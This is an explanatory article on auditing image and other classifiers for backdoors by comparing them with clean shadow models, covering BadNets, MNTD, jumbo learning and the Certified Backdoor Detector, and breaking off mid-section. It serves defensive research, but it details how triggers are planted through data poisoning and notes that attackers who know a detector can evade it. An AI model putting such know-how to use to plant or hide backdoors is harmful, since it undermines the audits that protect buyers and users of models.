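# Shadow Models as a Baseline for Detecting Backdoors in Deployed Classifiers

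## Why an auditor trains shadow models

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. When an input contains a certain pattern or feature, called the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

Many users of a classifier do not train it themselves, which gives attackers a chance to insert a backdoor. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes three ways this can happen: a supplier of training data can poison it, a company hired to run the training can tamper with the process, and a ready-made model can already contain a backdoor. An organisation that receives such a model may want an auditor to check it before use. The natural check is to compare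 it with a copy known to be clean, but the auditor rarely has one. The auditor can instead train shadow models to imitate the suspect model. If their training data are free of tampering, the shadow models indicate what normal behaviour on the task looks like, and a suspect model that behaves differently from all of them warrants further investigation.

### A stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the example that later work keeps returning to. They started with 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning). They then added copies of stop signs with a yellow square at the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. A model trained on the mixture learned both the ordinary task and the false association. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.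 Speed-limit is this backdoor's target class, and 90.3% is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary testing gives little warning of a backdoor. A cautious buyer sets a minimum accuracy and measures the model on held-out images, but those images don't contain the trigger sticker, so they never activate the backdoor. Adding more images of the same kind would not help. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% for the backdoored model and 90.0% for one trained without a backdoor. A second backdoored model, with a flower as its trigger, scored 90.2%.

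The two models differ more on individual classes. On clean speed-limit signs, the yellow-square model reached 82.9% against the honest model's 88.3%, but on warning signs it did better, with 93.3% against 91.0%. Gu and colleagues could see these gaps because they had trained the honest model themselves. A buyer who measured 82.9% would have nothing to compare it with. The buyer needs several honest models, because a five-point gap from just one could come from either the poisoned images or ordinary variation between training runs.

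### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor of this kind examines the finished model. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this task from screening the training data for poisoned examples and from screening each input for a trigger as it arrives. Screening the training data requires access to it. The defender in *SCR* (2026), a recent data-screening method, has the whole training set, control of the training and a few labelled clean samples, while a buyer has at most the clean samples. Some attacks also alter a trained model's weights without touching its training set, so screening the data would miss them.

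Screening inputs works only once the model is in service, which is late for a model that reads road signs in a car. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the developer of a safety-critical system cannot wait until an attacker has compromised a user. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the TrojAI programme at IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, similarly concentrated on finished models because organisations often know little or nothing about the data and process behind the models they acquire.

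Access to the model varies too. An auditor with white-box access can read the weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and collect outputs. Xu and colleagues assume that a black-box auditor receives a probability for every class, but in *STEP* (2026), a detection method for audio models, the auditor receives only the predicted label. The difference matters when comparing models' behaviour, because a model that is 99% confident of a stop sign returns the same label as one that is 55% confident.

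The auditor does not know the trigger and does not have the training set. Xu and colleagues assume the auditor has a small clean dataset, which in their experiments was about 2% of the size of the suspect model's training set. A clean model trained on so little data will usually be a weaker classifier, and they accept that their shadow models may perform much worse than the suspect. Popovic and colleagues object that many developers lack the hardware or expertise to train shadow models, and their own method searches for a working trigger using only the suspect model. Shadow models therefore suit an auditor with some resources, such as a model marketplace operator that vets the models it sells.

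### From privacy attacks to audits

The technique began as a way to extract secrets from trained models. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) asked whether a classifier reveals general properties of its training set, such as the accent of the speakers recorded for a speech recogniser. They trained many classifiers, some on data with a given property and some on data without it. They then trained a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart from their internals, and applied it to the model under attack. This attack, called property inference, originally assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and had full access to the model. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) rates the privacy risk as minor, because the attack exposes a general property of a dataset and nothing about a particular person. The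 general property an auditor wants to infer is whether the training set contained poisoned examples.

The name "shadow models" comes from Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They used black-box access to a model to infer whether a given record had been in its training set, a task called membership inference. They trained between 10 and 100 shadow models per dataset on data they controlled, so they knew which records each model had trained on. They then used the shadow models' outputs to train an attack model to separate members from non-members. The shadow models had to be trained similarly to the original model, using the same algorithm and structure if the attacker knew them, or the same cloud service if not.

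Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this into a statistical test, which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes as the main benchmark in the field. The full version trains shadow models with and without the record. A cheaper version trains only models without it, and is the closest forerunner of a clean-only backdoor audit. For each shadow model the attacker takes the confidence *p* in the record's correct label and rescales it as φ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. With μ and σ² as the mean and variance of those values, the score of the model under attack is

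Λ = 1 − Pr[*Z* > φ], where *Z* ~ N(μ, σ²).

A score near 1 means that a model not trained on the record would rarely classify it with such high confidence. When Carlini and colleagues allowed one false positive per thousand non-members, the version that needs less compute had a detection rate at most 20% below that of the full version.

An audit for backdoors can use this one-sided reasoning, but it requires more of its shadow models. The privacy attacker knows what the alternative is (the same training with one more record) and whether that record should raise or lower the model's confidence. Clean shadow models give the auditor no such information about a backdoor of unknown design. They also have to represent normal behaviour in general, so any difference between them and a clean suspect model counts against the suspect. Xu and colleagues tried a detector that learned only from clean models.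 It worked well in some cases and poorly in others, so they added simulated backdoored shadow models, trained on data they had poisoned themselves.

### The audit in four steps

1. **Train clean models.** The auditor trains several models for the suspect's task on untampered data, keeping as close as possible to the suspect's training recipe: architecture, data, optimiser, learning rate, number of epochs (passes through the data) and other settings. These models make up the reference pool, the set with which the auditor compares the suspect. Some methods put simulated backdoored models in the pool as well.
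2. **Choose probe inputs and a detection statistic.** Every model, the suspect included, receives the same kind of probe inputs. They might be ordinary photographs of road signs, random noise or images optimised for the purpose. The detection statistic reduces a model's outputs, or its weights under white-box access, to one number. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, use a model's median distance from the clean models.
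3. **Record the spread.** The auditor computes the statistic for each clean model, comparing it with the others in the pool and not with itself.
4. **Place the suspect.** The auditor computes the same number for the suspect and sees where it falls. Beyond a chosen threshold, the suspect counts as possibly tampered with. Turning its position into a probability takes a further condition, exchangeability, under which a clean suspect is statistically just another draw from the source of the clean shadow models.

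None of these steps uses the trigger, so the procedure works only if learning a backdoor also changes how a model handles inputs without the trigger. The road-sign experiment gives some evidence that this can happen, since accuracy on clean speed-limit signs changed when the training set contained stickered stop signs. But the change may be too small to stand out from the spread across shadow models, and an attacker who knows about the audit has an incentive to keep it small.

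### Measuring a detector on ten models

To measure how well a statistic detects backdoors, researchers test it on models they already know to be clean or backdoored. Suppose they test ten models, and a higher score means a greater distance from the pool. The five clean models score 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.4, and the five backdoored models score 1.2, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.1. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging a model.

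| Flag scores above | Backdoored models flagged (TPR) | Clean models flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 2.0 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, and it summarizes all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Here, the backdoored model scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

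The AUC is 0.84, but an auditor who wants no false alarms on these ten models catches only two of the five backdoors. Carlini and colleagues criticize the use of AUC in membership inference because it averages over every false positive rate (FPR), including rates that no one would tolerate in practice. One simple attack they tested was right about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%. The small sample is another limitation. With only five clean models, the measured FPR moves in steps of 20 percentage points, and a claim about an FPR of 1% needs at least a hundred clean models.

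### How an honest model can fall outside the pool

The method's main difficulty is that a suspect model can differ from the shadow models because of its data, architecture, training recipe or random seed, even when no one has tampered with it. The clean model that scored 2.4 in the example is one such case.

The seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, is the smallest of these differences. But *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that models that differ only in their seed can score equally well on ordinary tests and still behave differently under stress tests. Berta and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the initial weights produced very different decision boundaries, the lines along which a classifier switches from one class to another. They add that a provider cannot easily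 reproduce a training run exactly, even with fixed data and a fixed recipe, because of parallel computation and numerical error. The auditor can include this variation in the recorded spread by training the shadow models with different seeds. This takes computing time, especially when the models are large, and *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that privacy attacks typically need a large number of shadow models to capture the randomness in training data.

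Differences in training recipe are harder to cover, because the auditor may not know about them. Shokri and colleagues used Amazon's and Google's services to train models without backdoors on the same shopping records. On Amazon's service they used two configurations, which differed in the maximum number of passes through the data and in the strength of a penalty against overfitting. The resulting models had test accuracies of 46.8% and 50.4%. Google's service, which offered no settings, produced a model with 65.6%.

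The shadow models' training data also matter. When Shokri and colleagues replaced real records with synthetic ones built from simple statistics, the precision of their attack (the share of supposed training-set members that really were members) fell from 0.935 to 0.795. A privacy attacker can tolerate that loss, but an auditor with 2% of the suspect's data starts with a mismatch that can produce a false alarm against an honest supplier.

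In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the detector of Xu and colleagues on road-sign classifiers with different network designs. Its AUC was about 0.98 on the simple design used for its shadow models, but between 0.47 and 0.55, no better than guessing, on three designs absent from its training. It failed on these even though it is trained on simulated backdoored models as well as clean ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that models of different designs produce different outputs for the same probe inputs, and the detector was not trained on the new pattern.

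A network that keeps misclassifying one class may contain a Trojan or may be badly trained, and Reese and colleagues report that false positives of this sort were a major issue throughout TrojAI. The programme's test team responded by training its models to high accuracy and hardening them against inputs crafted to fool them, so that ordinary errors would be rarer. An auditor cannot control how someone else trained the suspect model.

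## Meta Neural Trojan Detection: clean shadow models with and without simulated backdoors

Xu and colleagues turned the audit into a working detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), and trained two versions of it. One used only clean shadow models, while the version they recommend also used simulated backdoored ones. They tested both on the same suspect models, so the results indicate how well an auditor can detect backdoors using only clean shadow models.

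### The suspects and the auditor's data

The main experiments cover five tasks: classifying handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), one-second spoken commands, Irish electricity-meter readings from homes and small businesses, and positive or negative film reviews. For each task, Xu and colleagues gave the supplier of the suspect models half of the public training set and the auditor 2% of the full set. On CIFAR-10, the supplier had 25,000 images and the auditor had 1,000. They describe the auditor's share as 2% of what the suspect trained on, but by these figures it is 4%.

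The shortage of data lowered the shadow models' accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, clean shadow models averaged 39.3% accuracy, while clean suspect models reached 61.3%. On spoken commands, the figures were 66.0% and 83.4%. The gap was small for digits (95.1% and 98.5%) and film reviews (72.6% and 74.7%).

Each task had 256 clean suspects, which differed only in their initial weights, and 256 backdoored suspects for each kind of trigger. A patch trigger overwrites a small part of the input, such as a square of between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels, while a blended trigger faintly covers the whole input. The film review task used only patch triggers, in the form of one or two inserted words, because words cannot be blended. Attack success rates were between 89.9% and 99.8%, and the backdoors lowered performance on clean inputs by at most 2.3 points.

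### Ten probe inputs and one score

The auditor sends ten probe inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, to a model *f* and joins the ten outputs end to end:

*R*(*f*) = [*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …, *f*(*x*₁₀)].

Each output contains a probability for every class, so a ten-class model yields a list of 100 numbers. A second, much smaller neural network, the meta-classifier, takes this list and returns a score for how likely the model is to contain a backdoor. This score is MNTD's detection statistic. The meta-classifier learns how to compute it during training instead of using a formula chosen in advance.

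Random noise would do as a set of probe inputs, but clean and backdoored models respond alike to most inputs, so random probes waste many of the ten queries. Xu and colleagues therefore tune the probes and the meta-classifier together. Let *X* be the set of probes, θ the meta-classifier's weights, and *b*ᵢ the label of shadow model *i*, which is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The auditor looks for the *X* and θ that minimise

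Σᵢ *L*(META(*R*ᵢ(*X*); θ), *b*ᵢ),

where *L* is a penalty that grows as the meta-classifier's answer moves away from the true label. The probes start as random noise. In each round the auditor passes them through the shadow models, passes the outputs through the meta-classifier and computes the penalty. Every step in this chain is differentiable, so the auditor can calculate how a small change to each pixel of each probe would alter the penalty, and then adjust the pixels and the weights together.

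These calculations require the weights of the shadow models, which the auditor trained. The auditor only has to query the suspect ten times. Without tuning, AUC fell by as much as 30%. Words cannot change by small amounts, so for film reviews the auditor tunes the numerical vectors that represent words inside the network and feeds them in directly. This requires access to that layer of the suspect, so the film-review results are not fully black-box.

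### Training on clean models alone

If every shadow model is clean, every label is 0, and a meta-classifier could minimise the penalty by answering "clean" to everything. For the clean-only pool, Xu and colleagues used a technique from novelty detection called one-class training, which fits a boundary around examples of a single kind. The auditor chooses the probes *X*, the weights θ and a threshold ρ that minimise

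½ ℓ₂(θ) + (1/ν) · (1/*N*) · Σᵢ max(0, ρ − META(*R*ᵢ(*X*); θ)) − ρ,

where *N* is the number of clean shadow models. In this version a high score means that a model looks normal. The middle term adds a penalty for each clean shadow model that scores below ρ, and the constant ν sets how heavy that penalty is. The final −ρ rewards a higher threshold, which pulls the boundary tight against the clean models. The first term measures the size of the meta-classifier's weights, and it stops the scores from growing merely because the weights do. A suspect that scores below ρ falls outside the boundary and counts as suspicious.

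### Jumbo learning

The second pool requires backdoored examples, and the auditor does not know which backdoor to simulate. Jumbo learning, as Xu and colleagues call their answer, draws a different random trigger for each simulated model. One formula covers all of them. It turns a clean input *x* into a triggered input *x*′ and replaces its label with a target class *y*ₜ:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·((1 − α)·*t* + α·*x*), *y*′ = *y*ₜ.

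The mask *m* is 1 where the trigger appears and 0 elsewhere, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The pattern *t* holds the trigger's pixel values, and the transparency α determines how much of the original input shows through. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.4 where the trigger's brightness is 1.0. With α = 0, the trigger replaces the pixel and the new value is 1.0, as with the sticker on the stop sign. With α = 0.9, the new value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, a change that is hard to see. Pixels outside the mask keep their original values.

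For each simulated model, the auditor draws a mask, a pattern, a transparency, a target class and a share of the data to poison (between 5% and 50%). One trigger in five covers the whole input, and the rest are small. The auditor then adds the triggered examples to the clean data and trains a model on the mixture. The full pool contained 2,048 models of this kind and 2,048 clean ones. Xu and colleagues made sure that no trigger setting from the suspect models appeared in the pool, but in the main experiment both sets of triggers came from the same broad family of patches and blends.

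### Results task by task

The table gives the AUC of both versions as a percentage, where 50% is equivalent to random guessing. Xu and colleagues do not give exact values for results at or below 50%.

| Task and trigger | Clean models only | Clean and simulated backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 61.63% | 99.77% |
| Digits, blended | 50% or less | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 63.99% | 91.95% |
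| CIFAR-10, blended | 73.77% | 95.45% |
| Spoken commands, patch | 87.45% | 99.90% |
| Spoken commands, blended | 85.91% | 99.83% |
| Irish meter data, patch | 94.36% | 98.10% |
| Irish meter data, blended | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 50% or less | 89.23% |

The jumbo version averages 97%. The clean-only version matches it on one row, comes close on another and is useless on two.

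Further tests used attacks outside the family that jumbo learning simulates. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign inputs from each class to the next class, so there is no single target class. A parameter attack retrains a finished model on generated data without changing the original training set. In a latent attack, the backdoor stays inactive until the user adapts the model to a new task. The jumbo version scored between 92.78% and 100% on all of these. Its AUCs were at least 89.38% on trigger shapes absent from its training, such as a heart, a diagonal line or a watermark.

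The clean-only version was erratic. On digits it reached 97.09% against the all-to-all attack and 98.83% against the latent attack, but did no better than chance against the parameter attack. On CIFAR-10 it scored 70.38% against the all-to-all attack and failed against the other two. Across the main table and these three attacks, it scored at or below chance in 5 of 16 cases.

### Why clean models were often not enough

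Xu and colleagues call this pattern an interesting phenomenon and leave its interpretation to future work, but some explanations can be tested against their figures.

The poor quality of the shadow models does not seem to explain the clean-only version's results. That version did worst on digits and film reviews, where the shadow models were nearly as accurate as the suspect models, and best on the Irish meter data, where the accuracy gap was 16 points. Accuracy is a crude measure of similarity, since two models with the same accuracy can still respond differently to an odd probe input, but more accurate shadow models would not obviously have made the method work.

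A second possibility is that some backdoors disturb a model's ordinary behaviour more than others. The Irish data support this. The patch trigger lowered the suspect models' performance on clean inputs by 1.7 points and the blended trigger lowered it by 2.3, the largest drop for each trigger on any task, and the clean-only version detected nearly all of the backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, the blended trigger reduced accuracy more than the patch did and was easier to detect. Spoken commands are the exception, because backdoors left accuracy almost unchanged but the clean-only AUC was still above 85%.

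On the digit task, Xu and colleagues noticed that jumbo training produced probes with small local patterns, while one-class training produced probes that looked more like whole digits. They speculate that the local patterns suit small triggers, and that the digit-like probes arise because one-class training has to fit the clean models as well as possible. If they are right, one-class tuning hinders detection, because it doesn't optimize probes to separate clean models from backdoored ones, and a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on inputs that resemble ordinary digits.

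The make-up of the clean pool probably matters as well. All the clean shadow models for a task were trained on the same small dataset and differed only in their initial weights, so the pool reflected only the variation between seeds. The suspect models, clean or backdoored, were trained on different data, and more of it. A one-class detector can flag a suspect as different from the pool, but it can't separate differences caused by a backdoor from harmless ones. Simulated backdoored models make that distinction possible. They were trained on the same small dataset as the clean shadow models, so differences between the two groups are more likely to come from the backdoor.

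### Shadow models that do not match the suspect

On CIFAR-10, the jumbo version reached AUCs above 90% despite the gap in accuracy, which was the first mismatch tested. Xu and colleagues then tested a second by removing the assumption that the auditor knows the suspect's architecture. They used six network designs on a cat-or-dog task and gave the auditor 10% of the training images. For each suspect design, the auditor trained 64 shadow models, half of them backdoored, of each of the other five designs. AUC ranged from 81.25% for ResNet-18 to 89.84% for DenseNet-121. With only 16 clean and 16 backdoored suspects per design, an AUC around 85% has a standard error of about seven points, so the ranking of the designs is unreliable.

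These results are far better than the near-chance results Yang and colleagues got when they tested MNTD on road-sign classifiers of unfamiliar designs, using shadow models that all had one simple design. Mixing several designs in the pool seems to prevent the meta-classifier from treating the traits of one design as signs of a clean model, although the two experiments also differ in their data and number of classes.

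In the next test, the auditor had no data from the suspect classifier's source. To audit digit classifiers, Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. To audit CIFAR-10 classifiers, they used ten roughly corresponding classes from TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs. TinyImageNet has no aeroplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels instead. The shadow models were only 81.6% accurate on the original digits and 34.0% on CIFAR-10.

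| Suspects | AUC with data from the same source | AUC with substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.77% | 98.82% |
| Digits, blended | 99.99% | 99.57% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 91.95% | 83.41% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 95.45% | 93.78% |

Only the CIFAR-10 patch result fell by more than two points. But Xu and colleagues report the architecture and substitute-data tests only for the jumbo version. There, a mismatch harms the clean and backdoored shadow models equally, and the contrast between them can survive. A clean-only pool has no such contrast, so these results give little evidence of how the same mismatches would affect it.

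### Pool size and cost

On one graphics card, a digit classifier took about 12 seconds to train and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, so the pool of 4,096 models took around 14 hours. After that, checking a suspect took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches each suspect for a small trigger and needs no shadow models, took 57 seconds per suspect. At those speeds, MNTD takes less total time than Neural Cleanse after about 860 suspects on the same task.

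Xu and colleagues obtained good results on digits and on CIFAR-10 with a smaller pool of 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, and AUC kept rising as they added more. For digits, a pool of that size takes under an hour to train. A later method, *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), needs only about 20 shadow models because it compares models on an unrelated task.

Shadow models for larger classifiers take longer to train. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) needed 2,462 seconds to train one shadow model for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. At that rate, training 4,096 of them on a single GPU would take almost four months.

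### Two detectors built on the same idea

Two other groups trained detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models at about the same time. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, also tuned the probe inputs together with a classifier applied to the outputs. With ten tuned patterns, AUC was close to 100% on digits and CIFAR-10, between 90% and 96% on road signs, and 92% on TinyImageNet. With ten patterns of random noise, it was 86% on digits and at most 59% on the other datasets, which supports Xu and colleagues' finding that tuning matters. The setting was easier, however, because Kolouri and colleagues trained the detector's models and the test models in the same way and assumed the auditor had enough data. When they trained the patterns on triggers of one size and tested them on another, AUC was between 80% and 83%.

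Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, leave out the tuning and use a fixed set of probes. They start from a black image, change one pixel at a time through every brightness value, and record the highest probability that each class reaches:

*S*ₖ(*i*, *j*) = max over *v* of *p*(class *k* | black image with pixel (*i*, *j*) set to *v*).

The result is one picture per class, and on average the pictures from backdoored models have sharper peaks. A classifier trained on the signatures of 300 clean and 300 backdoored models had a detection rate of 95.7% on digits and 88.5% on road signs, with triggers that were not in its training data. The rate fell to between 76.5% and 85.2% on digit classifiers with a design not used in training. The method needs no access to weights, but it takes about 200,000 queries for a 28×28 greyscale image with 256 brightness values, compared with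 ten for MNTD.

### Attackers who know the detector

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues found that attackers who knew the detector's probes and weights could always evade it. They therefore developed a randomised version, in which the auditor draws the meta-classifier's weights at random, keeps them secret and tunes only the probes. Against attackers who knew the method but not the weights, its AUC ranged from 75.60% to 97.27%, depending on the task. Without such attackers, it ranged from 84.39% to 99.97%.

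### Later tests and the choice of threshold

Other researchers have found MNTD less dependable on models they trained themselves. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) say that MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns perform well on known attacks but fail to generalise to new ones. This is hard to reconcile with the original results on unfamiliar triggers, but independent tests do show large drops in accuracy. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) built a collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers in four network designs, roughly half of them backdoored, then trained MNTD on 80% of it and tested on the rest. MNTD classified 64.2% of the test models correctly as a black-box detector and 92.5% after they adapted it to use white-box access. On three sets of models from the TrojAI programme, MNTD's accuracy was between 49% and 65%.

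Part of the problem is choosing a threshold. AUC does not depend on one, but an auditor with a single suspect model needs one to decide whether its score is too high. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) found that the best threshold for MNTD's training models differed considerably from the best one for the test models. Its experiments changed one setting of the test models' training recipe at a time and kept the detector's shadow models the same. Detection was highly sensitive to these changes.

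Xiang and colleagues measured the practical effect of this. Bo Li is an author of both their paper and the original MNTD paper, though the new paper also proposes a competing detector. They trained 20 backdoored models for each combination of three datasets and three triggers (a small noisy patch, a faint chessboard pattern and a blended noise pattern). For each dataset, they set MNTD's threshold to catch as many backdoored models as possible at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR).

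| Dataset | Patch | Chessboard | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 75% |

The average is 35.6%. K-Arm, a detector that searches for triggers, found 82.8% of the backdoors at the same FPR, so they were detectable.

A low TPR of this kind is compatible with a high AUC. Suppose that an auditor tests 100 clean models, and that 10 of them score above every backdoored model while the other 90 score below every one. A random backdoored model then beats a random clean one 90% of the time, so the AUC is 90%. But an auditor who accepts only five false alarms must put the threshold among those ten odd clean models, and catches no backdoors at all. More generally, an AUC guarantees only that

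TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/FPR.

An AUC of 95% or less does not guarantee a TPR above zero at an FPR of 5%. Xu and colleagues report an AUC of 91.95% for CIFAR-10 patches, which is too low to provide that guarantee. Their AUC of 99.77% for digit patches implies a TPR of at least 95% at the same FPR.

The difference between the two measures therefore cannot explain the whole discrepancy. On tasks such as digits and spoken commands, the original detector must have had a high TPR on its own test models. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which both papers tested MNTD, and MNTD also found most of the backdoors there in the re-test. It failed on road signs and house numbers, which the original paper did not include. CIFAR-10 is also the only one of the three re-test datasets for which Xiang and colleagues used the original paper's network design.

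Weaker poisoning is a less convincing explanation. Xu and colleagues' simulated models had at least 5% poisoned data, while the backdoored house-number models had between 0.4% and 2.7%. But MNTD missed nearly all of the road-sign models, which had 7.8%, within the simulated range, and it caught most of the CIFAR-10 models with 3%. The re-test did not vary these factors one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

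Even 35.6% slightly overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Xiang and colleagues chose the threshold knowing which suspect models had backdoors, and a real auditor wouldn't know that. The detector they propose in the same paper sets its threshold using a small number of clean shadow models instead.

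## Certified Backdoor Detector: a p-value from clean shadow models

Xiang and colleagues' Certified Backdoor Detector (CBD) needs no simulated backdoors. The auditor trains between 10 and 100 clean shadow models, computes one number for each, and flags the suspect model if its number is unusually high. MNTD's clean-only version also compared suspect models with a clean pool, and often did no better than chance. But it treated any departure from the pool as suspicious, while CBD tests for one particular effect that a backdoor should have on inputs without the trigger.

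### Local dominant probability

An attacker wants a trigger that still works when the picture is grainy or blurred. A model with such a backdoor assigns the stickered stop sign and the images near it to the speed-limit class. If the trigger changes the picture only slightly, the ordinary stop sign is close to those images, and random noise will sometimes make the model assign it to the speed-limit class too. Noise has the same effect on images from the other classes, and the speed-limit class is always the target.

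CBD's detection statistic, local dominant probability (LDP), measures this drift. For a model with *K* classes, the auditor computes it as follows:

1. Pick one clean image for each class, making sure that the model assigns it to that class.
2. Make 1,024 copies of each image, add fresh random noise to every copy, and record the class the model gives it. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
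3. For each image, work out the share of its copies that went to each class. The result is a list of *K* shares that add up to 1.
4. Average the *K* lists, class by class, and take the largest entry.

In symbols, with *x*ₖ as the image for class *k* and *p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ) as the share of its noisy copies assigned to class *j*,

LDP = max over *j* of (1/*K*) · Σₖ *p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ).

In this example, a task has four classes, and class 4 is the backdoor's target. In the clean model below, every noisy copy stays in its own class. In the backdoored model, images from each of the other three classes lose 0.4 of their probability to class 4.

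| Image | Clean model: shares for classes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Backdoored model: shares for classes 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0.4 |
| Class 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| Class 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Class 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Average | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.55 |

The clean model has an LDP of 0.25, the lowest possible value with four classes, and the backdoored model has an LDP of 0.55. The class with the largest average is also the auditor's best guess at the target class, and Xiang and colleagues count a backdoor as detected only if that guess is right.

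The calculation uses only predicted labels, so it would work for an auditor who cannot see the model's probabilities. But it takes 10,240 queries for a ten-class model, compared with ten for MNTD. The auditor also has to know the suspect model's architecture, because the shadow models use the same one.

The result depends heavily on σ. With very little noise, all copies stay in their own class and the LDP is 1/*K* whether or not the model has a backdoor. With too much, even a clean model may assign most copies to one class. Xiang and colleagues choose σ using only the shadow models, starting low and raising it until, on average, less than 10% of the noisy copies keep the class of the original image. On a ten-class task, that is no better than guessing, so the noise is far heavier than the four-class example suggests. This noise also raises the LDP of clean models. In one test on house-number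 classifiers, clean models had an average LDP of about 0.44, although the minimum for ten classes is 0.1. An auditor therefore cannot judge an LDP of, say, 0.6 without knowing how high the LDPs of clean models are on the same task.

### Conformal p-values and exchangeability

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn such a comparison into a probability by using ranks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the standard formula for outliers. For *N* shadow models and a statistic that is higher for suspicious models, it is

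*p* = (1 + number of shadow models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (*N* + 1).

If the suspect model scores higher than all 19 shadow models, *p* is 1/20, or 5%. The auditor raises an alarm if *p* is at most a level α chosen in advance, typically 5%.

The formula relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the values leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. If the suspect is clean, only chance decides which of the 20 models has the highest value. The suspect's rank is then uniformly random, whatever the values are. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) explains this in a proof for a test that looks for poisoned samples. A clean suspect therefore has exactly a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. Unlike the privacy attack of Carlini and colleagues, this reasoning does not require the values to follow a bell curve.

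The standard formula cannot produce small *p*-values from a small pool of shadow models. With ten shadow models, the smallest possible *p* is 1/11, or 9.1%, so a test at the 5% level would never raise an alarm. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found the same problem on six image datasets in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. At a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, a test with at most 50 clean reference images detected no outliers.

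### Discarding the largest shadow values

Xiang and colleagues change the formula in two ways. Let *c* be the number of shadow models with a lower LDP than the suspect, and let *m* be the number of shadow models the auditor decides to ignore because their values are too high. Their p-value is

*q*ₘ = 1 − (1 + min(*c*, *N* − *m*)) / (*N* − *m* + 1),

and the auditor raises an alarm if *q*ₘ ≤ α.

If *m* is 0, this simplifies to (*N* − *c*)/(*N* + 1), which is the standard p-value minus 1/(*N* + 1). This means *q* can reach zero, so a pool of ten shadow models can now produce an alarm at the 5% level whenever the suspect outscores all ten. A clean and exchangeable suspect does that one time in 11, so the true FPR is 9.1%.

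Removing the *m* largest values has a much greater effect. Suppose a suspect outscores 80 of 100 shadow models. With *m* = 0, *q* is 20/101, or about 0.20, which is unremarkable. With *m* = 20, the auditor ignores the 20 shadow models that scored higher, and *q* falls to 0.

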